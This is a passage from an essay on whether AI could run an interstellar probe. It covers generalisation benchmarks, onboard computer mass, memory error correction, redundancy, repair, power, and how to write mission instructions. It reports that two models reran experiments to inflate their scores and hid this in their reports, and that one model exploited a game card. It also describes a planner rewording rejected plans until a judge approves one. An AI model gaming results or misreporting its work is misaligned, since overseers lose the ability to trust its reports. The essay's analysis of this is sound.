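The last row assumes that the learner scores 0.05 in unfamiliar places for five years and 0.6 for the other 45. As the target becomes completely unfamiliar, the narrow system's score falls to 0.05, but the generalising system's falls only to 0.5. The limit Hein and Baxter describe therefore applies to narrow systems and to learners with no time to learn. A real planetary system could not be completely unfamiliar, since gravity and chemistry work the same way at Proxima as here.

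One proposed way around the limit is the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. It rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will increase its expected lifetime reward. But the proof depends on assumptions about the environment, and a newly arrived probe's assumptions may be wrong.

### Can current AI cope with the unfamiliar?

Researchers now use games to test this directly. Bedi (2026) describes ARC-AGI-3, in which an agent is given no instructions, rules or goal and has to work out what counts as winning. Scores depend heavily on the software around the model. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent on the public games when it could keep its earlier reasoning and a condensed history of its actions. The official set-up had discarded its reasoning after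 every action. In November 2026 OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard set-up and 100 per cent on one adapted for OpenAI's models. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that every trained system scores near zero on tasks outside its training.

Learning from repeated practice came more slowly. *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, by the research group Epoch AI, tests it with an obscure board game that models are unlikely to have memorised, and lets them take notes between attempts. In July 2026 Epoch AI found no improvement over 30 playthroughs. By October GPT-6 Astra was getting perfect scores on more than half its attempts, but only by exploiting one overpowered card, which the testers then banned. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 later became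 the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. A probe could practise some tasks ten times, such as recognising clouds, but it could not practise landing that way if it had only one lander.

ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* gives an idea of how such learning proceeds. Agents' average performance closely followed a log-sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, which implies that gains eventually level off. Learning speed doubled about every three months across successive generations of models. A probe would keep the learning speed of the model it launched with unless Earth sent it a better one.

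A probe could use the voyage to improve its own software in simulations, but the improvements might not carry over. EconoTimes' *AI Models Improved Agent Harnesses but Not Reliably on Unfamiliar Games* (2026) describes a study in which language models rewrote harnesses, the software that connects a model to its task. The new harnesses did better on the games used to develop them. On unfamiliar games the average gain was 2.8 points (95 per cent confidence interval −1.44 to 7.35), so there may have been no real gain.

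### Ellery's case for hybrid AI

Ellery's review recommends combining two traditions in AI, symbolic AI and neural networks. Symbolic AI applies explicit rules, so people can follow its reasoning, but it tends to fail when a situation doesn't fit the rules. Neural networks learn from examples and adapt better, but even their designers can't fully explain the networks' answers. Universe Today quotes his complaint that the networks "cannot learn from single examples" and need a lot of training data, which will be scarce in another planetary system.

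Ellery considers the knowledge-based neural network a promising hybrid. Programmers translate rules, such as "oxygen together with methane suggests life", into the connections of a network. Training on data then adjusts the connections, and another program turns the result back into rules that people or software can inspect. Ellery argues that the built-in rules constrain later learning. They would probably help, but training can also weaken a rule, and nobody would be aboard the probe to inspect what had changed.

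Ellery also wants more intelligence on board to handle repairs. The Daedalus design relied on repair robots, and he considers it unrealistic for a starship to carry a storeroom of finished spares for them. He proposes a small factory that could make any component from about ten basic materials. Scheduling the factory's work would be hard for the software because ten jobs on a single machine can run in about 3.6 million orders, and 20 jobs in more than two billion billion. He suggests genetic algorithms, which keep the better schedules from a random batch, combine and alter them, and repeat the process. They often find a good schedule without checking every possibility.

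Recent evidence supports the case for hybrids better than it supports the complaint about single examples. Universe Today notes that Ellery is not mainly concerned with large language models. These need enormous amounts of training data, but they could be trained before launch, and a trained model can often pick up a new task from one example in its instructions. They are weaker at strict planning. In *AstroReason-Bench Exposes LLM Gaps in Space Planning*, Voss (2026) reports on a test released in January 2026 in which language-model agents did much worse than specialised planning programs. The agents lost track of constraints, struggled with the number of possible combinations, and drifted from correct orbital mechanics in long plans. Much stronger models have appeared since. Even so, a probe's language model could propose a manoeuvre and leave an ordinary orbital program to check it, much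 as JPL's engineers ran Claude's Mars routes through a simulated rover.

Ellery concludes that a successful mission beyond a rapid flyby is unlikely without further advances. The more specific reason in his 2023 slides is that it was unclear whether AI could form and test scientific hypotheses in unknown environments. Researchers have since measured parts of that ability, mostly by having AI systems do research on AI.

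### How well AI does research

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested whether models choose good experiments. The model under test, called the Researcher, designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a Coder, which was always the same model, carried them out. Each attempt at one of the eight tasks could use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100 AI chip, within 120 hours overall. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, and compared the models with the best human attempt on each.

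Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that human standard (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so on average it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, though the quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months. If the same ratio applied to fuel, which nobody has tested, a probe with Opus 5.5's skill could learn from 200 metres per second of manoeuvres what a human expert would learn from 460.

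The tasks were easier than studying a strange planet in one important respect: the Researcher saw a score after each submission, while the orbiting probe would have no score to check whether it was right about the patch. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scores on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be chance, and the human experts never had to work without scores.

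The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was real or due to chance. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any later improvement smaller than that variation. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run. A probe with the same habit might mistake camera noise for a pattern in the patch's recovery.

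More thinking may reduce the number of experiments needed. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 reason at length between experiments, it often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for giving up, and its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38. The interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the result is also consistent with no improvement. If the effect is real, a probe that has to wait weeks for the next flare could use that time to reason.

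None of the 540 classified final submissions contained an invented component, meaning one with no precedent in published research. The human experts' submissions contained none either, so the tasks may not have called for invention. The result therefore may not show whether a probe could come up with the new ideas it would need.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 to invent a training method, with 3,000 hours of chip time each and no internet access. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. After an adjustment for its slower training, Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Newer models whose training data probably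 included the paper on the human method did better but still didn't fully match it.

For a distant probe, the models' reports are a bigger worry than their scores. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, and their reasoning shows that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 even noted that its aim was "to fish for better checkpoints", yet its final report gave the repeated runs no more than a brief mention, and Sol's report left them out.

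Epoch AI's researchers caught this by checking the work. Suppose the orbiting probe looks for methane 20 times with a test that gives a false positive 5 per cent of the time. On a planet without methane, the chance of at least one positive is 64 per cent. If the probe reports only that one, scientists on Earth will read about a false discovery 4.24 years later, and by then the probe may have spent its remaining fuel following it up. It would be safer for the probe to record its plan before each set of observations, report how many times it looked, and have separate software check the logs before any manoeuvre that uses a lot of fuel. Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI auditor in this way, with people confirming what it flagged, and it flagged none of the final submissions from the newest models. They credit careful prompts and task design for part of that, but a probe at an unknown planet would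 not have tasks designed to discourage cheating.

Choosing what to study is a separate skill that TasteVal does not measure. Anthropic tests it in a narrow field with TASTE, a set of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. For each pair, the model must pick the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. Human researchers agree with those preferences an estimated 77 per cent of the time. Fable 5, the best model tested, scored 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The probe would need this skill to decide to investigate the patch rather than keep measuring oxygen.

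Terminal-Bench-Science comes closer to natural science. It tests models on 70 research workflows from scientists' own work, and the best model listed, Claude Opus 5, completes 30 per cent. Worn instruments make such work harder. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who writes an AI newsletter, describes a study in which researchers deliberately broke a simulator that models relied on. Only a couple of the most powerful models coped, by measuring where the simulator was still accurate. A probe would have to check its camera in the same way after centuries in space.

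### The mass and power of an onboard computer

All these models depend on data centres, but a probe would have to carry its own computer. In 2018 Hein and Baxter estimated the mass of a computer with the power of a human brain, which they put at 10²⁰ operations per second. They started from a supercomputer that performed 25 billion operations per second per kilogram and assumed that this ratio would improve 100,000-fold by 2050, which gave 40 tons of computers. Adding 100 tons of solar cells, 100 tons of radiators and 20 tons of other equipment brought the total to 260 tons, which they expected to fall to dozens of tons in the 2060s. The radiators are heavy because a spacecraft has no air or water to carry heat away and has to radiate it.

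Present hardware is still far from that forecast in mass, but not in power. A server with eight H100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2022, weighs about 130 kilograms and uses up to 10.2 kilowatts:

| To reach 10²⁰ operations per second | Forecast for 2050–60 | H100 servers |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second per kilogram | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | about 6 × 10¹³ |
| Mass of computers | 40 tons | about 1,600 tons |
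| Power | about 100 MW | about 130 MW |

The comparison overstates the H100's performance, because AI chips reach these speeds with less precise arithmetic than supercomputer ratings normally use. However, newer chips are more efficient, and nobody has tried to make a data-centre server light. A flight computer would also need protection from radiation, which adds mass or reduces speed. Hein and Baxter noted that spacecraft processors were about a hundred times less powerful than those on Earth.

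The target of 10²⁰ matters more than any of these corrections. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by many orders of magnitude, and a probe needs to do science rather than simulate a brain. A language model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, takes up 500 gigabytes at four bits per parameter and would fit in the memory of one eight-chip server. Complete solar arrays on today's spacecraft produce roughly 0.1 kilowatts per kilogram near Earth, a tenth of what Hein and Baxter assumed for the cells alone, so the server would need about 100 kilograms of arrays. With radiators, the whole system might weigh a few hundred kilograms before spares and shielding. It is unclear whether a model of that size could work out what the patch was, given how the larger systems have done so far.

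With less power, the probe would think more slowly, but not necessarily worse. A 100-watt supply charging a battery could run the server for about 14 minutes a day, which might be enough to study a patch that takes weeks to return. That schedule would be useless for steering a camera through a fast flyby unless the probe saved energy for the encounter. A craft of a few grams could not carry the server and would have to use a small model on a specialised chip.

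Solar panels would get almost no light between the stars, so Hein and Baxter would leave the main AI switched off until the probe arrived and have simpler software run the cruise. On a flight to Proxima at 0.01*c*, the main computer would have to start up after more than four centuries without power.

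## Keeping computers, memory and machinery working for millennia

In some ways, a computer lasts longer switched off than running, because no heat or current is wearing out its circuits. But cosmic rays would still hit its chips throughout the four-century flight, and it could not repair its memory until it restarted.

### Flipped bits and broken parts

In spring 2010, Voyager 2's science data began arriving in the wrong pattern. Engineers traced the problem to a single flipped bit, a stored 0 that had become a 1 or the reverse, in the computer that packages the data. NASA JPL's *Engineers Diagnosing Voyager 2 Data System Update* (2010) reports that engineers sent a command to reset the bit on 19 May and that readable science data was arriving again by 23 May.

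They were lucky that the bit had not failed permanently. Lakdawalla (2010) quotes a member of the mission's team on the plan for a permanent failure: "we'll have to send a program to exclude that location". A memory chip on Voyager 1 did fail permanently in 2023.

A bit has only two possible values, so a computer can restore a corrupted one exactly, any number of times, using only power. But when a part breaks, the probe has to replace it, make a new one or manage without it, and its stores will eventually run out.

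A charged particle passing through a chip knocks electrons loose, and if enough of them collect in one memory cell, the bit flips. Over the years, this radiation also damages the material itself. *Solar and Galactic Cosmic Rays Observed by SOHO* (Curdt and Fleck, 2015) reports that the solar panels of SOHO, a solar observatory that has worked outside the Earth's magnetic field since 1996, lost 22.5 per cent of their output in 17 years. The paper attributes about 40 per cent of that loss to bursts of protons from the Sun, which an interstellar probe would soon leave behind, and most of the rest to cosmic rays, which would keep hitting the probe throughout its journey.

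Mechanical parts wear out even without radiation. Lubricants evaporate, seals harden and solder joints crack. Joe Westlake, who directs the NASA division that runs Voyager, told Foust that power is "probably one of our last concerns" for the mission's survival. He is more worried about a fuel-tank diaphragm that is breaking up and could disable the thrusters, which keep the craft's antenna pointed at Earth.

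### How a computer finds a flipped bit

An error-correcting code is extra data from which a computer can restore a limited number of corrupted bits exactly. The mathematician Richard Hamming published a simple one in 1950. In its smallest useful form, it stores four bits of data in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 of a seven-bit word and puts check bits in positions 1, 2 and 4. The computer sets each check bit so that the number of ones in a certain group of positions is even:

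| Check bit | Positions in its group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 |
| 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 |

Suppose a particle flips the bit in position 6. The groups for check bits 2 and 4 now contain an odd number of ones, while the group for check bit 1 still contains an even number. Adding 2 and 4 gives 6, the position of the flipped bit, and the computer flips it back. If two bits in the same word have flipped, the sum gives the wrong position. The computer therefore has to keep rereading its memory, a routine called scrubbing, to correct the first flip before a second one occurs in the same word.

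SOHO's data recorder uses a Hamming code and rereads each 16-bit word every 29 minutes. Curdt and Fleck report that in quiet periods it corrected 0.5 to 1.3 bit flips per minute in two gigabits of memory. Its designers stored each bit of a word on a different chip, so that a particle hitting one chip could not flip two bits of the same word. At SOHO's usual rate, two separate flips should occur in the same word between checks about once in 17 years. Curdt and Fleck mention one such double error, in November 1997.

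The European star-mapping satellite Gaia used a stronger code. It had 32 check bits for every 64 bits of data and could recover the data even if two memory chips failed completely. Hansen, Hillman and colleagues, several of whom worked for the company that made Gaia's computers, found that the computers had corrected every recorded error.

### A gigabyte for a thousand years

The best protection is to start with memory whose bits rarely flip. Measurements on Gaia give a rate of about 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ flips per bit per day, close to a common estimate of 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ for ordinary memory on the ground. Bits in SOHO's older chips flipped about 50,000 times as often. *A Case for Application-Aware Space Radiation Tolerance in Orbital Computing* (2024) gives a range of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ for commercial memory in orbit, which includes SOHO's rate.

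Suppose a probe stores three copies of a gigabyte, which is 8 billion bits. Once a day it compares the copies and corrects any bit that disagrees with the other two. An error survives only if two copies of the same bit flip on the same day. If *p* is the chance that one bit flips in a day, the chance of this is about 3*p*² for each bit. Multiplying by 8 billion bits and 365,250 days gives the expected number of uncorrected bits in 1,000 years:

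| Memory | Flips per bit per day | Flips in one unprotected gigabyte | Uncorrected bits, three copies | Uncorrected bits, five copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-level estimate | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 44,000 | 0.000002 | about 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Gaia | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 50,000 | 0.0000025 | about 10⁻¹⁶ |
| SOHO, highest quiet rate | 8.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.5 billion | more than 6,600 | 0.02 |

With memory like Gaia's, the chance of even one uncorrected bit in a thousand years is about 2.5 in a million. For the 500-gigabyte language model considered in the last section, the chance is about one in 800. With memory like SOHO's, three copies would not be enough, because comparing them every hour would only reduce the 6,600 errors to about 280. With five copies, the chance of even one error would be 2 per cent.

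The rates would probably be higher between the stars. Galactic cosmic rays caused 94 per cent of SOHO's bit flips over one solar cycle, and the rate rose by a factor of about 2.5 when the Sun's magnetic field deflected fewer of them. A probe beyond that field would lose its protection. But even at ten times Gaia's rate, the risk with three copies of a gigabyte would be only about one in 4,000.

The calculation depends much more heavily on the assumption that flips are independent. The Saturn probe Cassini had about as many flips as its builders had predicted, but far more uncorrectable errors than they expected. Swift and Guertin (2000) explain in *In-flight observations of multiple-bit upset in DRAMs* that single particles were flipping several bits at once, and that a design flaw in the error-correction circuit made matters worse. This was a common-cause failure, in which one event or flaw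 defeats several redundant copies at once. Suppose that one flip in a million on the interstellar probe also flips the same bit in a second copy. The expected number of uncorrected bits then rises from 0.0000025 to 0.15, a factor of about 60,000.

Builders can reduce this risk by keeping the copies on separate chips in different parts of the craft. But separation does not help if a faulty program writes the same wrong value to all three, because the copies will still match in the daily comparison. It would be safer to keep at least one copy of the mission specification in a form that no program can overwrite, such as a pattern etched in metal. Even perfect storage would not keep the probe's goals from changing if its software could learn, a problem that a later section discusses.

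Scrubbing also has to continue while the main computer is off. If the probe kept three copies in memory like Gaia's and compared them only on reaching Proxima after 424 years, an average of about 0.17 bits per gigabyte would be wrong. Daily checks would cut that to about 0.000001. Ordinary working memory also loses its contents within seconds of losing power, and flash memory, which stores each bit as trapped electric charge, can leak enough charge over decades to lose data. A small computer would therefore have to stay on throughout the flight to check and rewrite the stored data.

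### When voting makes things worse

Gaia's designers also used redundant processors. Three ran the same program while a circuit compared their outputs. If one processor's output differed, the circuit disabled that processor until a scrubbing routine had resynchronized it with the others. This worked because the processors recovered from their errors.

The arithmetic changes when the failures are permanent. Let *r* be the chance that one unit is still working. A majority vote gives the right answer if all three units work, with probability *r*³, or if exactly two do, with probability 3*r*²(1 − *r*). The chance that the group works, leaving out failures of the voting circuit, is therefore:

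R = 3*r*² − 2*r*³

Suppose that each unit lasts 50 years on average and fails at a constant rate:

| Time since launch | Chance that one unit works | Chance that three voting units work |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 35 years | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 years | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 424 years | 1 in 4,800 | 1 in 7.7 million |

The vote is an advantage only while *r* is above one half. Below that, two units are unlikely to still be working, as the vote requires, and a single unit is more reliable.

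Repair makes the group much less likely to fail. If the probe can replace a failed unit within a week, the group fails only if a second unit breaks down during that week. The chance of this happening within 1,000 years is about 4.5 per cent, but the probe would use about 60 replacement units.

The probe could use fewer units by running one at a time and keeping the others switched off. If units did not age until they were switched on, the probe would need 17 for a 99 per cent chance of having a working one throughout the 424-year flight. Over 10,000 years it would need about 235, because the number grows roughly in line with the time. These figures are optimistic, because real spares age in storage and a batch made together may share a flaw.

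### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Mathematicians have studied how far redundancy can go in principle. One of the first was John von Neumann. In the lectures published as von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, he assumed that each part gives a wrong output with a fixed probability ε every time it operates, independently of all the others. If the three inputs to a majority vote are each wrong with probability η, and the part that takes the vote can also fail, the chance of a wrong result is:

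η* = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

If a voting part has a 0.5 per cent chance of error (ε) and its inputs are wrong 2 per cent of the time, its output is wrong about 0.6 per cent of the time. Repeated voting can hold errors down if ε is below one sixth, but the result can never be more reliable than the last part, since nothing checks the final vote. For a whole network, von Neumann's first method needed ε below 0.73 per cent and roughly tripled the number of parts with each successive step of the computation. A computation 160 steps deep would have needed about 10⁷⁶ times as many parts.

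Von Neumann's second method avoided both problems by carrying each signal on a bundle of thousands of lines. The signal counts as a yes if at least 93 per cent of the lines are on, and as a no if at most 7 per cent are. After each operation, other parts mix the lines at random and push the bundle back towards one extreme. With ε at 0.5 per cent, a bundle of 1,000 lines fails in about 3 per cent of operations, and a bundle of 20,000 fails in fewer than one in 10¹⁸. He considered this impractical with the components of his time.

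Modern transistors flip bits so rarely that a few copies are usually enough, as on Gaia, and these errors fall well within the rate of about 1 per cent that von Neumann's method can tolerate. Parts that fail permanently are a bigger problem for a probe because they keep giving wrong outputs. If parts last 10,000 years on average, 1 per cent of them will be dead after a century and 2 per cent after two. Without replacements, his method would stop working long before a typical part failed.

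In *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization* (2008), the computer scientist Peter Gács asks whether a machine could also repair its own organisation. He considers a long row of identical cells, each of which repeatedly updates its state based on its current state and those of its neighbours. Any cell may make an error at any step. Gács groups the cells into colonies, each of which acts as one cell of a second, more reliable row. Colonies of those cells form a third row, and so on. Each colony repairs isolated errors, so damage reaches the next level only when roughly two errors occur close together. If the chance of damage at one level is ε, it is about ε² at the next. A chance of one in a thousand would fall to roughly one in a million, then one in a trillion.

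A large burst of errors can destroy a colony, or leave behind a false one whose cells detect no error. Under Gács's rules, cells that conflict with their neighbours become empty, and the neighbours then fill the gap. He also builds the repair program into the rule that every cell follows, so errors in the stored data cannot change it.

An infinite row of this kind can preserve information forever. Any finite row must eventually lose it, but this is less of a problem for a probe than it sounds, because the storage time grows faster than any fixed power of the number of cells. Gács leaves the constants in the formula unspecified, so an engineer can't use it to calculate how many cells to build. The proof also assumes that an error changes a cell's state but never its rule, which means that the hardware never breaks. In an earlier paper, *Self correcting two dimensional arrays*, Gacs (1989)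 wrote that there were reasons to think many of the techniques would also work for permanent faults, but did not prove it. A probe that switched such a memory off would lose the protection, because the cells have to keep correcting errors, which takes power and produces heat.

In *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, Sandberg and Armstrong (2012) allow whole copies to be destroyed, provided the survivors can replace them. If each copy has a chance μ of destruction in a given period, and the risks are independent, the chance of losing all *N* copies in that period is μ to the power *N*. With a fixed number of copies, this chance stays constant, so eventually all of them will be lost. Indefinite survival therefore requires continually adding copies, but Sandberg and Armstrong proved that the number can grow as slowly as the logarithm of time.

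Suppose that each copy has a 10 per cent chance of destruction per century. With three copies, the chance of losing all of them is 0.1 per cent per century, which makes a loss more likely than not within about 70,000 years. Now suppose that the probe starts with three copies and adds another whenever its age reaches 5 centuries, 25 centuries, 125 centuries and so on. The first stage carries a risk of 0.5 per cent and the second 0.2 per cent. After that, each stage lasts five times as long as the one before, but the risk per century is ten times lower, so the risk halves from stage to stage:

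0.5% + 0.2% + 0.1% + 0.05% + … = 0.9%

The chance of surviving for ever is therefore about 99.1 per cent. The probe would need 8 copies after a million years and 13 after a billion. If it added a copy only each time its age grew tenfold, every stage after the first would carry the same risk, and it would eventually lose everything.

A probe could easily hold 13 copies of a file, but it would struggle to replace the hardware that holds them. Over the first million years in this example, the probe would lose and replace about 7,600 copies, and the total would keep rising roughly in proportion to time. The proof also assumes that the probe replaces a copy much faster than it loses one.

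Keeping the copies independent is even harder, because those on one craft share a hull, a power supply and a repair system. Sandberg and Armstrong expect the main risks in practice to be those that affect every copy, and they show that indefinite survival is impossible unless such risks fall towards zero. If there were a 1 per cent chance every thousand years that a collision would destroy the craft, it would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting 100,000 years, however many copies it carried. Several craft flying far apart would do better, but only if a survivor could replace a lost one.

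### Spares, factories and repair robots

Project Daedalus's repair robots, called wardens, would have had to keep the craft working for only about 50 years, while a beryllium shield of up to 50 tonnes protected it from erosion. On a 1,000-year voyage, spares become the main difficulty. A probe with 10 tonnes of equipment that lasts 50 years on average would need 200 tonnes of replacements over that time.

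Hein and Baxter suggest carrying raw material and a 3D printer, and recycling worn parts as feedstock. If the probe recovers 99 per cent of the material each time it recycles, it loses 2 tonnes in 1,000 years and 20 tonnes in 10,000. Ellery's small factory would benefit from the same recycling. No one has run such a system in space for one complete cycle. Hein and Baxter note that existing and near-term manufacturing in space mostly produces structural parts, which are much simpler than pumps or processors. The factory would also wear out, so it would have to make its own replacement parts accurately enough that errors did not build up.

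Computer chips are the hardest parts to make on board. A machine that prints the most advanced ones weighs about 150 tonnes, and making a chip takes hundreds of steps and very pure materials. But a thousand spare chips weighing 10 grams each would add only 10 kilograms, so a probe could carry finished chips and make the heavier, simpler parts itself. It would still need to protect the chips from radiation, and Hein and Baxter describe radiation protection for the onboard AI as a neglected subject.

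Some chips may be able to repair part of the damage themselves. In 2016, engineers from NASA and the South Korean university KAIST described a transistor that heats up when current passes through its gate, the part that switches it on and off. Radiation traps charges in the transistor's insulating layers, and the heat releases them. In laboratory tests, flash memory recovered about 10,000 times. This could extend a chip's life considerably, but it would not mend a broken wire or a cracked solder joint.

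The probe would also need some way to fit the new parts. Robots can now do simple handling work reliably under good conditions. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 per cent success. General-purpose language models are less dependable at controlling robots. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested them on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

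Suppose a repair takes 20 steps and a robot succeeds at each one 96 per cent of the time. It will complete the whole repair without a mistake only 44 per cent of the time. If it notices each failure and can retry the step once, its chance of completing the repair rises to 97 per cent, and with two retries to 99.9 per cent. The most important factor is therefore whether a mistake leaves the part intact. The robot can usually recover from dropping a screw, but it may not be able to recover from snapping a connector.

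A probe's repair robots would have some advantages over factory or home robots. Their surroundings would hardly change, and the builders could give every unit they service handles, simple fasteners and a known position, then rehearse each repair thousands of times on Earth. The robots would also have to repair one another, so the probe would need at least two, with joints and cameras designed for replacement. The tests from 2026 make this work look achievable for a mission of decades, but they provide little evidence about robots working unattended for centuries, because nobody has run any for that long.

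### Power after centuries

All this maintenance needs electricity. The plutonium in Voyager's power source has a half-life of 88 years, so it would produce about 3.5 per cent of its original heat after the 424-year flight to Proxima and less than 0.04 per cent after 1,000 years. Americium-241, which European engineers are developing as an alternative, has a half-life of 432 years. It would still produce about half its original heat on reaching Proxima and a fifth after 1,000 years.

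Americium initially gives off less heat per gram than plutonium. A generator that turned 5 per cent of its heat into electricity would need roughly 90 kilograms of americium at launch to supply 100 watts after 1,000 years. A large probe might be able to carry that much, although the devices that convert the heat also deteriorate. After 10,000 years, the americium would produce only a ten-millionth of its original heat, and no realistic amount of extra fuel could make up for that.

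Uranium-235 decays so slowly that a nuclear reactor's unused fuel would be almost unchanged after 10,000 years. The probe could leave the reactor off until it arrived, but its control mechanisms and cooling system would then have to work after millennia in the cold. Solar panels would be useful near the target star if they survived the trip. Curdt and Fleck used the slowest decline they measured on SOHO to calculate a half-life of 113 years for the panels' output. At that rate, panels exposed for the whole flight to Proxima would arrive with about 7 per cent of their original output. It would be better to pack them behind shielding or make new ones on arrival.

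For a voyage of centuries, a combination of power sources looks more practical than any single one. A small americium generator could run the computer that checks the memory, and on arrival it could provide the power to start a reactor or unfold the panels. On a voyage of 10,000 years, the generator would run down long before arrival, so the probe would have to run a reactor at low power or restart it from time to time, and replace the reactor's moving parts as they wore out.

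## Writing instructions for situations no one foresaw

A probe could arrive with its power supply working and its mission specification intact, and still do something its builders would have forbidden if they had thought of it.

Builders could give the probe fixed rules, a numerical objective, ranked principles, or software designed to reason as they would. These approaches can lead to different decisions in the same emergency.

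### A leaking probe and a moon that may have life

Suppose a probe is orbiting a giant planet at Alpha Centauri. It has finished 80 per cent of its survey of a moon with an ocean under the ice, and it estimates a 10 per cent chance that something lives there. Then a dust grain punctures its fuel tank. In three months the tank will be empty and the probe will no longer be able to steer. An answer from Earth would take more than eight years.

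Bacterial spores from Earth may have survived the voyage inside the electronics. Suppose that one crash in 100 would release living bacteria into water where they could grow. The probe has three obvious choices:

| Choice | Chance of hitting the moon | Chance of contaminating its ocean | Survey completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the survey, then dive into the planet | 2% | 1 in 5,000 | 100% |
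| Dive into the planet now | almost none | almost none | 80% |
| Stop and wait for instructions | 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 80% |

Waiting is the most dangerous choice because the gravity of the planet's other moons would slowly change the drifting probe's orbit, and some of the new orbits would cross the moon's path.

NASA has faced a similar problem twice. It steered Galileo into Jupiter in 2003 and Cassini into Saturn in 2017, while it could still control them, so that neither could hit a moon that might support life. COSPAR, the international committee that sets guidelines for planetary protection, has asked missions to Jupiter's moon Europa to keep the chance of contaminating an ocean below 1 in 10,000. By that standard, the leaking probe should dive now. But people on Earth had years to decide what to do with Galileo and Cassini.

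### Four ways to write the specification

Fixed rules are the easiest instructions to check before launch. Suppose the builders wrote three: complete the survey, never land on a moon that may have life, and enter safe mode if fuel is leaking. If a leak starts near such a moon, the safe-mode rule makes the probe wait, which is the worst choice for protecting the moon. Without that rule, the probe would finish the survey, including a low pass over the moon, because the second rule only forbids landing.

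The builders could instead forbid any manoeuvre with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of contamination. But suppose the survey needs four more passes, each with a 0.5 per cent chance of a crash and so a 1 in 20,000 chance of contamination. The probe may make all four, although their combined risk is about 1 in 5,000, twice what the builders meant to allow. A limit on the whole mission, like COSPAR's, closes this gap and leaves only the dive, but it works because somebody foresaw accidental contamination.

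With a numerical objective, the answer depends on the size of the penalty for contamination. If the whole survey is worth 100 points, the missing part is worth 20. Leaving aside any data lost in a crash, finishing is worthwhile unless the penalty is above 100,000 points, because a 1 in 5,000 chance of losing 100,000 points is an expected loss of 20. The probe would finish the survey if the penalty were 10,000 and dive if it were a million. The builders therefore have to decide whether contaminating the ocean is worse than losing a thousand complete surveys. If they want the penalty to apply only when the moon is inhabited, the break-even figure rises to a million. If they forget about contamination, the penalty is zero and the probe finishes the survey.

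Builders who rank principles instead of relying on such sums still need a number for how small a risk the probe may ignore. If protecting other life ranks above completing the survey, the probe dives. Taken strictly, though, that ranking would have prevented the survey from starting, because every pass near the moon carries some risk.

They also have to rank every pair of principles that could conflict. Hein and Baxter discuss HAL, the computer in Arthur C. Clarke's *2001*. HAL has orders to hide the purpose of the voyage from the two pilots, and having to keep up the deception makes it break down.

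A stored judge could handle more surprises. The builders might train it on their discussions, their past decisions and the history of spaceflight, then use it to predict what they would choose. In this case it would probably recommend the dive, based on the precedents of Galileo and Cassini. It might also suggest an option that nobody had listed, such as photographing the moon from a safe distance for two months before diving.

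AI developers already combine written principles with judgement. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, organises the company's guidance around five values. OpenAI wants its models to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) introduces a document that explains to Claude what the company intends and why. Knowing the reasons should help in a new situation, as when a probe that knows why it must not land on the moon also has grounds to avoid a risky pass.

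However, well-written instructions do not guarantee good behaviour. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* describes itself as the final authority on the company's vision for Claude, but acknowledges that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour may not always match the text. A probe's builders could likewise store perfect instructions on board and still launch a system that departs from them.

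A judge is also vulnerable to the software it supervises. If the judge wrongly approves 1 per cent of dangerous plans, and its errors are independent, a planner that rewords a rejected plan 300 times has a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one version approved. To guard against this, the judge would need to recognise a resubmitted plan and count the attempts.

A combination looks safer than any one of the four. The builders could set a few firm limits on harm to others, each covering the whole mission, and let the judge choose within them. The limits would still protect the moon if the judge reasoned badly, and the judge could handle the many decisions the limits do not settle.

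### Good scores and wrong lessons

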